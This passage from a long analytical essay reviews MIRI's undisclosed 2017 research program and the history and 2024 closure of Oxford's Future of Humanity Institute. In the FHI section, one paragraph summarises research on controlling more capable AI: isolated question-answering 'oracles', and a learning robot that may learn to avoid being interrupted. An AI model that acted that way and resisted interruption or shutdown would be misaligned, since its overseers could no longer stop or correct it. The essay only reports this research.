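The program may therefore have cost anywhere from about $4 million to $12 million, and other reasonable assumptions would widen the range. In both cases, more than three quarters of the cost falls in 2019 and 2020, so the range would narrow considerably if MIRI disclosed what share of its spending in those years went to the program. If the share were half, for example, the range would be $7.6 million to $9.6 million. Disclosing the share seems unlikely to help anyone build a dangerous AI.

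Some costs would be hard to classify even with full access to MIRI's accounts. Kmett, the Haskell programmer, earned about $828,000 over 2019 and 2020, more than anyone else ProPublica lists for either year. MIRI had hired him partly to pursue his own goal of better programming languages, but he also helped with recruiting and contributed to its engineering projects. An accountant could reasonably assign all of his salary to the program or very little of it.

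The table also stops at the end of 2020. If the rescue attempt took 5 percent of MIRI's spending in 2021 and 2022, which is another assumption, it would add about $0.6 million.

### What former staff have described

Since outsiders can't read the research, they depend on former staff for an independent view of how the work went. Jessica Taylor was a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017 and worked on logical induction. Taylor (2021), in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, recalled that MIRI became very secretive about research around 2017, and that she learned almost nothing about the projects many of her colleagues were working on. (CFAR is the Center for Applied Rationality, a workshop organization in the same social circle.)

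MIRI told its researchers not to ask one another what they were working on, because someone with a secret project might then have to reveal that it existed. Instead, researchers were supposed to describe their projects to an executive, who could connect people working on similar things. If she remembers this correctly, two people down the hall from each other could have been stuck on the same problem and found out only if an executive noticed. Her account also implies that secrecy inside MIRI was well under way before the public announcement of November 2018.

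Taylor left as the program was starting, so she can't explain how it ended. Most of her post is about mental health, both her own and that of the community around the two organizations, and others disputed her account of what caused the problems. She published a follow-up that December, and the LessWrong team used its comment section to test separate votes on quality and agreement (*Experimental Two-Axis Voting*, 2021). Soares replied there that many of her claims seemed rooted in truth but strangely distorted. Taylor thanked him for trying to correct the record and said that nobody's memory was perfect.

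In the same comments, Taylor doubted that MIRI's private research was as good as its earlier public research, partly because MIRI had put out far fewer good publications since 2017. The drop is weak evidence about the quality of the private work, because a group that stops publishing will have fewer publications however good its research is. Taylor also said that disillusionment might be leading her to overestimate the change.

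*Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023) gives a closer look at how secrecy affects research. It is a written dialogue about the year Kwa spent in a small MIRI group that Soares mentored from September 2022. (Bird Concept and Raemon are LessWrong usernames.) The group was separate from the 2017 program but shared some of its leaders and worries.

Soares kept most of his detailed ideas from the people he was mentoring because he thought the ideas were close to insights that could make AI more capable. The team needed his approval to pass on what he did share, though members could decide for themselves whether to share their own ideas. Kwa found it hard to tell their ideas from his. The purpose of the project was to absorb Soares's way of thinking, so before sharing anything the team would have needed a long conversation about which insights came from which,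 and this discouraged them from sharing at all.

As a result, the team heard some criticism late. Kwa recalled that when they eventually talked to Buck Shlegeris, who had worked at MIRI, he pointed out enough problems that Kwa would have left the project earlier if he had known about them. This is one person's recollection, but it identifies a decision that secrecy delayed, which general complaints about closed research usually don't do. Kwa also cited the team's inexperience, Soares's unusual research methods and difficulty communicating with him, but he thought the team would have had worse prospects without Soares.

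Soares saw the rules differently, saying he had meant the team to owe its privacy obligations to Vivek Hebbar, one of its members, and to follow Hebbar's judgment. He accepted that this perhaps hadn't reached everyone. A participant in the later discussion said a struggling team might still have reason to keep quiet. If sharing its ideas carried a 15 percent chance of speeding up dangerous AI whether or not the project succeeded, a team with little hope of success could easily do more harm than good. By the end, Kwa worried less about sharing most of the team's work, because a year of it hadn't produced anything impressive.

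Bird Concept had also heard former MIRI employees complain that managers asked them to build part of a project without explaining what the project was for. Kwa had heard similar complaints, though his own team worked differently. If those employees were on the 2017 program, the complaints would be evidence that poor execution helped cause its failure, because programmers make worse choices when they don't know what their code is supposed to do. But the complaints are secondhand, and neither Bird Concept nor Kwa said what period they were about.

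### MIRI turns to policy

In December 2020, Bourgon promised more news once MIRI's plans were firmer. MIRI published its next strategy update in January 2024.

Part of the reason for the gap is that MIRI had usually reported on its research when it asked for donations, and it stopped asking. MIRI (2024) explained in a separate end-of-year update that it hadn't held a formal fundraiser since 2019 because it had received major support in 2020 and 2021 and had scaled back its research ambitions. Contributions rose from $7.6 million in 2020 to $25.8 million in 2021, the year after Soares admitted the failure. A few large gifts could account for the increase, and they may have had nothing to do with the admission. Still, MIRI's income offers some reassurance to organizations that fear admitting failure will ruin them. The money also gave MIRI less reason to explain itself to smaller donors for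 several years.

Bourgon, by then chief executive, wrote the January 2024 update. He quoted Soares's 2020 statement but didn't say which of the three causes MIRI now accepted. He reported that MIRI had spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans, supporting some research on a smaller scale and discussing the risks with others in the field. In 2023 it had made policy and communications its main priorities, ahead of alignment research. The policy goal was an international agreement to halt progress toward AI smarter than humans.

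He gave two reasons for the change. MIRI had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and it had found the public and policymakers more receptive than it expected. More capable language models had contributed to both, since they impressed some MIRI staff as well as the public. One staff member dissented in the update, arguing that research was still what MIRI did best and should remain a substantial focus.

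Bourgon didn't say how much the failed program had contributed to MIRI's pessimism about technical solutions. It probably contributed something, since it was MIRI's largest attempt to find one. If so, part of MIRI's case for halting AI development rests on an experience that outsiders can't examine. This is a limited problem, because most of the case rests on arguments that MIRI has published at length, but a detailed account of the failure could have been useful evidence for its new campaign.

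### The questions under the 2025 fundraiser

In December 2025, MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million. A commenter on the EA Forum announcement asked for a concrete list of MIRI's outputs and budget over the previous several years. Anticipating that MIRI might object that some information was too dangerous to publish, the commenter suggested that for any project it couldn't describe, it could still give the hours of work, the general type of project, whether it was still running and what had come of it.

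Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, answered in a personal capacity. He agreed that MIRI had kept its research private for fear of speeding up dangerous AI, but said it had a different reason for not publishing exhaustive lists of outputs and budgets. It wanted the freedom to try many unusual things, each with a small chance of working, without having to justify every one in detail. He said MIRI appealed to donors who were comfortable with that, and he thought donors who wanted to buy a specific, measurable result should give less to MIRI.

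This is a coherent way to run a charity, and it's honest to tell donors so. But by an employee's own account, MIRI could have published the missing costs and preferred to keep its flexibility, so concern about information hazards doesn't explain their absence.

The commenter then asked which projects had succeeded, which had been justifiable failures and what they had cost. Sabien counted the Agent Foundations work and a recent book by Yudkowsky and Soares as clear successes. He named "the research push of 2020/2021", an ambitious project involving many people, as a failure. He thought it had been "absolutely the right bet" but had resulted in essentially nothing. He gave no cost, explaining that MIRI generally decides whether something is worth doing and then looks for the resources.

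He may not have meant the 2017 program. His description fits it fairly well, but by 2021 MIRI had already declared that program largely a failure and was trying other things. He could have been dating the 2017 program by the years when it collapsed, or he could have meant a separate effort that began while MIRI was looking for a replacement. In *Experimental Two-Axis Voting* he had described his job at the time as non-technical, mostly operations and communications, so he may not have followed the research closely. If there was a second large project, its failure has been explained even less than the first one's.

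Sabien also said that MIRI seems well calibrated about its projects' chances of success, meaning that about a fifth of the projects it gives a 20 percent chance succeed. Outsiders cannot check this for the hidden research, because MIRI stopped publishing its predictions after 2018.

### Wei Dai and the older plan

Late in 2025 Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to LessWrong, reopened an older argument about MIRI's strategy. Before the 2017 program, MIRI had hoped that it or a similar group would build Friendly AI, its term for a powerful AI with humane goals. Dai thought this had been a bad plan even given what was known at the time.

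Dai worried most about mistakes that a small team can't see. A team building such a system would have to settle difficult philosophical questions, and if only one member was good at philosophy, nobody else could catch that person's errors. He would have been more comfortable if thousands of first-rate researchers had examined the ideas over years or decades, as cryptographers do with a proposed public standard. He wrote that MIRI planned nothing like this, and that the need for speed and secrecy ruled it out.

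Another participant, who had spent years on one of MIRI's later plans, agreed that Yudkowsky had been somewhat overconfident but disagreed about how much. This person argued that some people's overconfidence doesn't prove that nobody could know when an AI design was safe. Plenty of people wrongly believe that their homemade encryption is secure, but experts can still build encryption that probably is. The analogy is limited, since experts trust their encryption largely because other experts have tried and failed to break it.

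Dai's objection also applies to the 2017 program, though less strongly. He worried that one hidden mistake in a finished AI could be catastrophic. A research program that produces nothing does far less damage, but it can waste years on an error that an outsider would have spotted quickly.

The debate also showed how little of MIRI's history is common knowledge. The participant who had worked on the later plan didn't know when Yudkowsky and others had given up the earlier one, so someone in the thread asked an AI search tool for a timeline.

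### How far MIRI's defense goes

MIRI deserves considerable credit for admitting the failure. Because the research was secret, it could have ended the program without saying so, and hardly anyone outside would have known. MIRI's executive director said publicly that his own favorite project had largely failed, less than four years after it began. He listed poor execution by MIRI first among the possible causes.

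Sabien may have meant this program when he said the push was the right bet. If so, dismissing his claim because the project failed would be outcome bias, since even a one-in-twenty chance of solving a central problem in alignment could easily be worth $12 million. But judging a bet requires knowing both the stakes and the odds that seemed reasonable at the time. MIRI didn't publish its odds, so outsiders can accept that the bet was good only if they already trust MIRI's judgment.

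The case for continued secrecy depends on which of Soares's three causes is correct. In MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), he worried mainly about what would happen if the research succeeded, so a wrong theory would be fairly safe to publish. If the theory was sound and MIRI executed it badly, a more capable group might get it to work, with good or bad results, and caution makes more sense. Since Soares couldn't say which cause it was, some caution was reasonable in 2020.

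Keeping the research private is harder to justify now. By 2024, MIRI itself thought that dangerous AI might need few or no algorithmic advances beyond existing methods. If that's right, publishing a slow and unfinished alternative to gradient descent would add less danger than it seemed to in 2018. MIRI might answer that even a small added risk is too much when human survival is at stake.

As of late 2026, no public account of the program's technical work is easy to find. Neither the January 2024 strategy update nor the 2025 fundraising post presents any findings from it. Some of the program's ideas may have been published under another name, since MIRI said in 2020 that it might carry them forward in a different form.

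A postmortem should answer five questions, and MIRI has come closest to answering why the program ended. Its leaders lost hope because the work was too slow, though they couldn't say what had made it slow. Only an outline of what people tried is public, consisting of a set of aims and a programming language. Outsiders have to guess what share of MIRI's total spending went to the program, and they know almost nothing about what the researchers found.

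There are a few scattered remarks on what they should have done differently. In 2025, Sabien said that projects need an owner with a clear and ambitious vision, and that small, clear projects succeed more often than large, vague ones. He apologized that this felt "sort of useless". Bourgon's 2020 update contains a more promising lesson. When the pandemic closed the Berkeley office, many researchers moved to quieter places and lived alongside their colleagues. Bourgon reported that they got feedback on their ideas faster, ran more experiments on the questions that mattered most to their decisions, and changed direction more often. He called the move away from the 2017 research the biggest of these changes. If faster feedback led MIRI to stop the program, slower feedback may have kept it going too long, while MIRI was spending $6 million a year. Bourgon didn't say how much earlier the researchers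 could have known to stop.

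## The Future of Humanity Institute from its founding to its closure, 2005 to 2024

FHI left a much fuller public record than MIRI's undisclosed program did, mainly because two people wrote accounts of what happened. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) is an insider's account by Sandberg, who joined the institute in January 2006 and stayed until it closed. *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025), a chapter of a book about people who work on catastrophic risks, expands Ough's earlier article on the closure. Both accounts rely mostly on FHI's own staff. Oxford answered Ough's detailed questions with a short general statement and the faculty's chair declined to comment, so the faculty's side of most events is missing.

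### Outside money inside a faculty

In 2005 James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who wrote about the future, gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in the university's history. A small part of it funded FHI for three years. The institute's home was the Faculty of Philosophy, where Bostrom already worked. In the early years he had only three salaried researchers.

Donors paid for the institute, but its staff were university employees and its money passed through an account in the faculty. Outsiders cannot easily find an agreement that sets out who could make which decisions, so they have to infer the faculty's powers from particular cases.

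Faculty members from outside FHI sat on its appointment panels, so it helped if a candidate's work made sense to other academics. Sandberg recalled that FHI found it nearly impossible to appoint senior researchers whose discipline belonged to another faculty. Ough noted that new staff also had to fit into Oxford's pay structure, however generous the donor.

Even after FHI won a grant, getting the money could take a lot of administrative work. In one case, after the funder and the university had both approved a small grant, FHI's administrators had to read and write 308 emails before the money reached the institute's account in the faculty.

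FHI gave its researchers contracts of two or three years, partly by choice. Oxford made it practically impossible to dismiss anyone, so short contracts let Bostrom take a chance on unusual people. Sandberg estimated that FHI offered an extension to about 30 percent of the people it hired. But the faculty had the final say on renewals, so it could close the institute by letting the contracts run out.

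### The turn to AI, 2009 to 2017

At first, FHI worked mostly on the ethics of human enhancement, especially the use of technology to improve people's mental abilities. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risks, meaning threats that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence*, which he published in 2014. FHI held its first conference on AI in January 2011 and gave the guests an early manuscript of the book. It hired Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012 as technical AI safety researchers.

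Some of the early research was about keeping control of a system more capable than its operators. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examined whether people could safely use an "oracle", an isolated AI that can only answer questions. Armstrong later worked with Laurent Orseau on a problem with off switches. If a learning robot loses reward each time people interrupt its task, it may learn to avoid being stopped. They looked for ways to train such a system to behave as if it would never be interrupted.

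Other researchers surveyed AI experts about when machines might match human abilities, or studied competition between AI developers. Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman used a mathematical model to show that a winner-take-all race can push developers to put speed ahead of safety. That pressure remains even if somebody works out how to build a safe system. In 2017 Allan Dafoe joined FHI to start a program on AI governance, the study of how companies, governments and international bodies should manage the technology. The program grew into the institute's largest team.

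### Two grants and a rush of hiring

Until 2016 FHI received a little over £4 million from the Oxford Martin School (which Martin's gift had created), the reinsurance company Amlin and private donors, plus some academic grants. The money came with conditions. Amlin, for example, paid for research on whether insurers were all relying on the same flawed models of catastrophes. FHI researchers found this work useful, but it didn't fit naturally with the rest of the institute's work.

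After *Superintelligence* was published, Open Philanthropy became FHI's most important funder. *Future of Humanity Institute* (2017), Open Philanthropy's notice of its first large grant to FHI, reports that FHI's income and spending were each about £1 million a year. Of the £1.6 million grant, £1 million went into reserves, which had been £327,000. With larger reserves, FHI could offer jobs without first waiting to hear about a grant.

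The funder also had reservations. It thought that a large share of FHI's most valuable work came from Bostrom himself, whose research already had funding, and that he gave junior staff little guidance, so more money might bring less than proportional results. It didn't call his choice to spend his time this way unreasonable.

A year later, Open Philanthropy committed far more. Its *Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) describes awards of up to £13.4 million over three years for work on AI risk, biosecurity and "macrostrategy", FHI's word for how present actions affect humanity's long-term prospects. The Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) describes the donation as the largest in the philosophy faculty's history. Open Philanthropy paid only £6 million up front and set the rest aside for recruiting staff.

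The full amount would have averaged about £4.5 million a year, more than four times what FHI was spending in 2017. FHI could spend the money only as fast as it could hire, and every appointment had to go through a faculty that was used to filling posts only occasionally.

| Year of award | Funder | Amount | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute | $1.8 million | AI research |
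| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | £1.6 million | Reserves and junior staff |
| 2018 | Open Philanthropy | Up to £13.4 million | AI risk, biosecurity, macrostrategy and training |
| February 2020 | Open Philanthropy | $0.9 million | Doctoral students |
| May 2020 | Open Philanthropy | $1.6 million | Research Scholars Programme |
| 2021 | Open Philanthropy | $3.1 million | Early-career researchers |
| November 2021 | Open Philanthropy | $0.4 million | Administration |

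The European Research Council also awarded €2 million for a project on making decisions under deep uncertainty. Open Philanthropy lists eight awards to FHI totaling about $20.4 million, including two smaller grants that the table omits.

Much of the new money went to people early in their careers. The Research Scholars Programme, which the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt led from 2018, gave young researchers two years at the institute to explore and learn. FHI also funded doctoral students from across the university. Shortly before the pandemic, it peaked at about 40 staff, not counting interns, summer fellows and visitors. By October 2019 they had filled nearly every usable space in the office.

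### The freeze of 2020

In 2020 the faculty stopped FHI from raising money and hiring, according to the institute's closing statement. Ough dates the hiring freeze to late that year and attributes it to the university. The faculty was part of the university, so the two accounts may differ only in wording, but they leave some doubt about who made the decision.

The freezes on hiring and fundraising had exceptions. FHI occasionally negotiated permission to hire, and the $3.1 million award of 2021 was to go through Oxford. Open Philanthropy sent the $400,000 for administration through an outside charity, Effective Ventures Foundation UK. Longterm Wiki's *Future of Humanity Institute* dates that grant to November 2021. In December 2022, Open Philanthropy gave £1.5 million through the same charity toward the office that FHI shared with other organizations, according to Good Ventures' *Effective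 Ventures Foundation* (2022). Presumably neither sum had to pass through the faculty's accounts.

The university had also not accepted a grant during the first year of the pandemic. FHI researchers had built a COVID-19 forecasting service that reached 10,000 users a day, and one of them, Jan Kulveit, wanted to extend it to medium-range forecasts for the whole world. A philanthropic funder offered to pay for the expansion, but it never happened because the university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because Kulveit's team would have used it to hire outside software engineers.

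A large part of the 2018 grant also went unused. Sandberg attributed this first to the faculty's limited capacity to handle hiring and then to the freeze, but he gave no figure. According to its grant notice, Open Philanthropy had committed about $12.25 million by January 2021, when it last updated the amount, and the rest still depended on successful hiring. At $1.30 to the pound, that is about £9.4 million of a possible £13.4 million. If Open Philanthropy committed nothing more, FHI never received the remaining £4 million, roughly. The unused total could be higher, since FHI may not have spent everything that was committed.

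FHI's funding is much better documented than MIRI's program costs, but how much FHI spent is still uncertain. Adding up the headline grants would overstate its spending.

With short contracts and little hiring, the institute shrank without any mass dismissal. Lead researchers and most junior researchers left. By June 2022, staff numbers had fallen back to their 2017 level.

### Departures and rescue plans

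The largest team left in 2021. Dafoe's program had become the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), and DeepMind, Google's AI company, had offered him a senior job. GovAI explained in its announcement that the university wouldn't let him hold both positions, and that the center could stay part of Oxford only if he did. It therefore became an independent nonprofit, and the EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI* dates the change to June 2021.

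Sandberg instead wrote that GovAI left to escape the faculty's bureaucratic restrictions. The two accounts are compatible, because Dafoe's new job determined when GovAI left, but GovAI had considered a nonprofit before he received the offer. It expected a nonprofit to involve much less administrative work, and most of its members were already based outside Oxford.

A commenter on the announcement of GovAI's independence asked how a group co-led by a DeepMind employee could study the regulation of AI companies. GovAI later published rules on conflicts of interest. When it relaunched, Dafoe was its president, with an advisory role, and Ben Garfinkel led it as acting director. At that point, GovAI was legally and financially separate from FHI but still in the same building, and Garfinkel was still a research fellow at FHI and head of its AI governance team.

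In August 2021 Cotton-Barratt also resigned, in a letter to Bostrom that he shared with FHI staff and some of the institute's allies. He praised Bostrom as an intellectual leader but wrote that Bostrom delegated badly and had little interest in communicating with staff. He also thought Bostrom had put his own research ahead of relations with the university, and that this had hurt the institute. Open Philanthropy had noticed Bostrom's limited attention to junior staff four years earlier, when FHI was much smaller and the consequences were less serious.

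Someone passed the letter to the faculty. Cotton-Barratt told Ough that he had hoped it would help FHI improve. Bostrom thought Cotton-Barratt had meant well, but estimated that the letter set the institute back administratively by about a year.

FHI's leaders asked Open Philanthropy to urge the university's vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy. Staff said the request was badly received. The leaders also discussed leaving Bostrom in charge of research and bringing in a chief executive to manage everything else. That would have addressed much of Cotton-Barratt's criticism but left the faculty in control of hiring.

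Other proposals would have taken FHI out of the Faculty of Philosophy. It could have joined one of Oxford's colleges, which are partly self-governing, moved to the Faculty of Physics, or left the university. Talks with the physicists failed, and FHI staff suspected the philosophers of blocking the move but offered no public proof. GovAI had shown that leaving Oxford was possible, and by July 2022 it had received nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy, as well as money from other funders. But many at FHI were reluctant to give up their connection with Oxford.

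Everyday operations were getting harder. Tanya Singh, who had held several senior operations jobs and sometimes worked 22-hour days, left in June 2022, and the faculty replaced her with a part-time administrator. That year FHI also lost the ability to update its website. Some staff hoped for support from the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, who was planning large donations to work on humanity's long-term future, but his business collapsed late in the year amid revelations of fraud.

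### The 1996 email and the closure

On 9 January 2023, Sandberg posted a document on Twitter for Bostrom, who doesn't use the site. It contained an apology and a 1996 email that Bostrom, then 23, had sent to a mailing list for transhumanists (people who hope to use technology to radically improve human biology). In the email he wrote that black people were less intelligent than white people, and gave this as an example of a blunt statement that he liked and believed to be true. He also used a racial slur when describing how he thought other people would hear the statement.

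Bostrom published the email because he had learned that Émile P. Torres, a critic of his ideas, had found it and was likely to release it. He said he had apologized to the mailing list within a day of sending the email and now repudiated the email completely. He also wrote that whether genes contribute to differences in cognitive ability between groups was outside his expertise. Critics saw the email and the apology as evidence that concern for the far future was a cover for eugenics. Some FHI staff disapproved of the apology, and one former member called it insensitive.

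The university suspended Bostrom while it and the faculty investigated. He couldn't contact his colleagues or do any work for FHI. Staff wanted to know whether the institute would survive, but the university wouldn't discuss this with them because it was a matter for the director, whom they weren't allowed to speak to. FHI therefore had no one who could negotiate for it during its last full year.

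In August 2023 the university told Bostrom that it didn't consider him a racist and thought his apology was sincere, and he returned to his duties. A few months later, about three years into the freeze, the faculty decided not to renew the contracts of the remaining staff. Bostrom says the university told him the email hadn't affected the decision, and the order of events doesn't show that it did.

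Some staff learned of the closure almost by accident. In March 2024, a university IT worker told Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher who had joined FHI in 2019, that the institute was closing and that he would have to return his computer. FHI closed on 16 April 2024. The philosopher Toby Ord, one of its longest-serving researchers, organized a gathering at a pub, gave a eulogy and then posted the closing statement on the website.

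### What became of the AI research

Most of FHI's best-known AI governance research had moved to GovAI almost three years earlier, so the closure didn't end it. The surveys of AI experts also continued outside the institute. Katja Grace, who led a much-cited survey with FHI colleagues in 2017, helped repeat it in 2022 and 2023, and AI Impacts still gathered such forecasts. FHI also had competitors and collaborators, including Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which former FHI administrator Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had helped start in 2012.

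Technical researchers had been leaving FHI for years before it closed. Jan Leike, who spent some time there, later helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI systems on people's judgments of their answers, and became head of alignment at OpenAI. He left for career reasons well before the closure, so his later work doesn't show what FHI would have done if it had survived.

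Several senior staff took their research elsewhere when FHI closed or shortly before. Armstrong co-founded a company that is trying to build fundamentally safe AI. Eric Drexler, who had argued at FHI that many specialized AI services could do the work of a single system with goals of its own, continued to study AI strategy and governance. Ord first worked on AI governance at the Oxford Martin School, according to Ough, and by 2025 he was at Forethought, an independent nonprofit in Oxford that studies the transition to superintelligent AI. Sandberg joined a new institute in Stockholm, where Ough expected him to study as wide a range of subjects as he had at FHI.

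The closure ended FHI's own program for bringing people into the field, which had let young researchers spend two years among philosophers, computer scientists and biosecurity experts without having to teach. The freeze had already kept most new research scholars from joining. At least one useful piece of AI safety work came from this mix of disciplines: Owain Evans and two research scholars produced a widely used test of whether language models give truthful answers.

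Oxford kept working on AI after it closed FHI. The philosophy faculty already had the Institute for Ethics in AI, whose *About the Institute* lists safety and governance among its subjects. Within four months of the closure, the university announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the same faculty, with entirely new staff and more emphasis on classical philosophy.

The largest loss may be research that nobody began. In 2020 FHI had money for more AI safety researchers and plenty of applicants, but then it could hardly hire any. Some of those applicants presumably found similar work elsewhere. Nobody seems to have published how many posts FHI had planned to fill or what the new researchers would have worked on.

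## Competing explanations of the Future of Humanity Institute's closure

Former FHI staff mostly agree about the order of events but disagree about the causes. The 2020 hiring freeze needs more explanation than the closure, because an institute with staff on short contracts will eventually run out of people if it can't hire. The faculty has not publicly explained the freeze, so outsiders must rely on one insider's long report, a few sentences from the university, an online argument among people who knew the institute, and one journalist's reporting.

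### Sandberg's final report

Sandberg's final report is the closest thing FHI has to an official account of itself. It entered Oxford's research archive on 12 April 2024, four days before the closure, so he finished it while still working for the faculty he was criticizing. He took comments from colleagues, but he was a researcher and gave no sign of having seen the faculty's deliberations. He warned at the start that his account would be neither unbiased nor complete.

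| Part of the report | Pages |
|---|---|
| Contents and introduction | 7 |
| History | 12 |
| Research and outreach | 39 |
| Lessons | 5 |
| Acknowledgments, past mission statements and logos | 4 |
| Pictures | 25 |

The lessons include a section called "Where we failed", which is about 180 words long, roughly half a page out of 92. The section on what FHI did well is about twice as long, and part of it is a complaint about the faculty. Sandberg wrote that the insistence on conventional academic careers had sometimes practically blocked FHI from hiring people from under-represented groups.

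FHI put too little effort into university politics and getting to know people to keep a stable relationship with its faculty. Several times, it made serious mistakes in communicating with other parts of the university because staff misjudged how people would take a message. As FHI grew, it also somewhat failed to replace its early, informal way of working with a structure that suited a larger organization.

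The first of these is a substantial admission from Sandberg, who blamed the faculty for much else, but he gave no examples. Anyone running a similar institute would want to know what one of those messages was, who took it badly and what happened next.

In his history of the final years, Sandberg instead described "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". He didn't try to work out how much of the trouble came from each side. He also left out Cotton-Barratt's resignation letter, the 1996 email and Bostrom's suspension. That is understandable in a document he called an epitaph, but someone who read only this history wouldn't know that FHI had no working director for more than half of 2023.

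It's also hard to tell from the report whether FHI could have avoided its failures. In his advice to anyone who wants to start another FHI, Sandberg wrote that playing down things like organizational politics, credentials and mainstream acceptance was part of what made the institute what it was. He recommended shielding eccentric researchers from the university's bureaucracy, and added in parentheses that one shouldn't ignore institutional politics. If neglecting politics helped FHI do its best work and also helped get it closed, paying more attention to politics would make such work harder, and he didn't estimate by how much.

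Sandberg was more direct in his blog post *Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024), where he wrote that FHI closed because it didn't fit the surrounding administrative culture. He compared Oxford to a coral reef full of corners where fish can hide, and FHI to a fish that had grown too big for its hole. It could either stay exposed to predators or enlarge the hole and upset its neighbors. He also wrote that FHI's staff shared a picture of the future that may have needed more constant challenge, a possible weakness in the research that isn't among the failures listed in the final report.

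### Oxford's statements

Oxford has given at least three versions of a short statement about the closure. In *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, a report in the student newspaper Cherwell, a spokesperson announced the decision and thanked the research team without giving a reason. Daily Nous, a news site for academic philosophers, received nearly the same statement, plus a prediction that researchers elsewhere at Oxford would continue the work. The site noted that the reasons for the freeze weren't public. In the version Ough received months later, the university said only that it regularly considers how best to organize its research.

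It isn't clear from these explanations who made the decision. The spokesperson said the university had closed the institute, while the Future of Humanity Institute said the faculty had refused to renew contracts. In the later version, Oxford wrote only that "the decision was made".

Bostrom told Ough that the reason the university gave him was a lack of "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI. This account is secondhand, though Oxford hasn't contradicted it. It is plausible, because even Sandberg, who had no wish to defend the faculty, described its capacity to handle hiring as limited.

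A shortage of administrators explains the freeze better than it explains the closure. By late 2023 FHI was a small group of researchers, who should have needed less managing, but it had lost its own administrators and depended on the faculty's. So the freeze may have shrunk the institute while leaving the faculty with more of its administrative work.

Even so, FHI had a donor willing to pay for administration, and nobody has explained why money couldn't have solved the problem. The faculty also soon accommodated a new AI lab.

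### The argument over FHI's management

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the former administrator, dealt with the faculty for four years in FHI's earlier years. In a comment that Ough quoted, he wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Elsewhere in the same discussion, he guessed that Bostrom's poor handling of the relationship with the faculty was the biggest single cause of the closure.

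Ó hÉigeartaigh said Oxford had behaved very badly at points, but not much worse than one should expect from a very old institution with more than 10,000 employees. Bostrom had chosen to be there and had benefited from the university's reputation, especially early on, so Ó hÉigeartaigh thought he should have either learned to work within its rules or moved the institute elsewhere.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought FHI's independence had been worth the conflict. He accepted that Bostrom had probably made many mistakes in dealing with the university. But he had watched other organizations in similar positions give in to outside pressure and stop producing interesting ideas, and he couldn't think of one that had kept its independence as long as FHI. On that view, 19 years was a success. He contrasted FHI with the Cambridge institutions where Ó hÉigeartaigh had since worked, but offered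 little evidence about them in the discussion, and several people objected.

Ó hÉigeartaigh replied that Habryka was conflating intellectual independence with ignoring the host's administrative procedures or being on bad terms with the people who run them. He advised institutes that intend to do strange research to try to be easy to deal with in other ways.

The known complaints mostly support him. According to Ough, the university criticized FHI staff for using Gmail instead of Outlook and for traveling without risk assessments. FHI also once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, so the faculty paid the monthly charges. FHI could have avoided these problems without giving up any of its ideas. Habryka's argument is much stronger on the hiring rules, because an institute that hired only people with conventional academic careers would have done different research.

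After talking privately with other people from FHI, Habryka came to agree more with Ó hÉigeartaigh. He still thought the university had done some unreasonable things, but he agreed that a lack of empathy and practicality toward it had hurt both sides. Another person who had handled relations with the faculty, in their case for three and a half years, divided the blame differently from Ó hÉigeartaigh but thought his view deserved weight.

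A researcher who joined in October 2021 recalled having an office about twenty feet from Bostrom's but interacting with him only in one group call and one or two email threads in more than a year. When the researcher's manager left in mid-2022, nobody took over. This account is good evidence that FHI was badly run by then, but it does little to explain what caused the freeze, which had already driven out many of the people who might have run FHI better.

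In an early 2023 post urging Bostrom to step down as director, an anonymous critic claimed more specifically that the faculty had stopped FHI from hiring until it resolved its administrative problems. If so, the freeze was originally meant to make FHI fix those problems, which it failed to do, rather than to close it slowly. No named person seems to have confirmed this, and the critic was writing to persuade.

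### What Ough found

Ough did more than anyone else to bring these accounts together. For his November 2024 article in Asterisk, he read Cotton-Barratt's letter and interviewed Bostrom, Sandberg, Cotton-Barratt and other former staff. All the former staff he interviewed believed that the freezes on hiring and fundraising were part of an attempt to throttle FHI. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they had presumably discussed the matter with each other for years and were judging the motives of people in another office.

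Several of them told Ough that relations had worsened after Chris Timpson became chair of the faculty in 2018. Timpson declined to be interviewed. He may have had good reasons, since much of what he knows probably concerns individual employees, but one of the people best placed to explain the freeze still hasn't done so.

Ough is close to his subject. He says he was a "breathless young newspaper reporter" when he first visited FHI in the mid-2010s, and his publisher calls him embedded in the field of existential risk. Bostrom has posted the chapter about FHI on his website. Still, Ough published a good deal that was unflattering to Bostrom.

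Ough's *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, the book that contains the chapter, came out in July 2025, eight months after the article. Its most useful addition is an FHI veteran's account of a shared document from 2019 in which staff listed threats to the institute's existence and voted on them. Many suggested some version of "administrative headwinds", and some specifically predicted a hiring freeze. Another suggestion, which got ten votes, was that too much of FHI's research stayed in private documents and so had little influence. The veteran noted that the list itself seemed to have stayed private and had little influence too.

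The staff saw the danger about a year before the freeze. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar, told Ough that Bostrom led autocratically and overrode the warning signs. She thought his stubbornness was good in a philosopher but bad in the head of an institute with political problems. The document is consistent with her view, but Ough didn't report whether Bostrom had read it or tried to act on it.

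Cremer also thought that a good part of FHI's research was of low quality and might even have been harmful. She thought researchers should study the institutions and incentives that produce all existential risks, rather than sort the risks into separate categories such as AI and pandemics. Nobody has suggested that the faculty acted for these reasons, but her criticism bears on how far to trust an insider's 39-page account of what the institute found.

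### Testing the explanations against the dates

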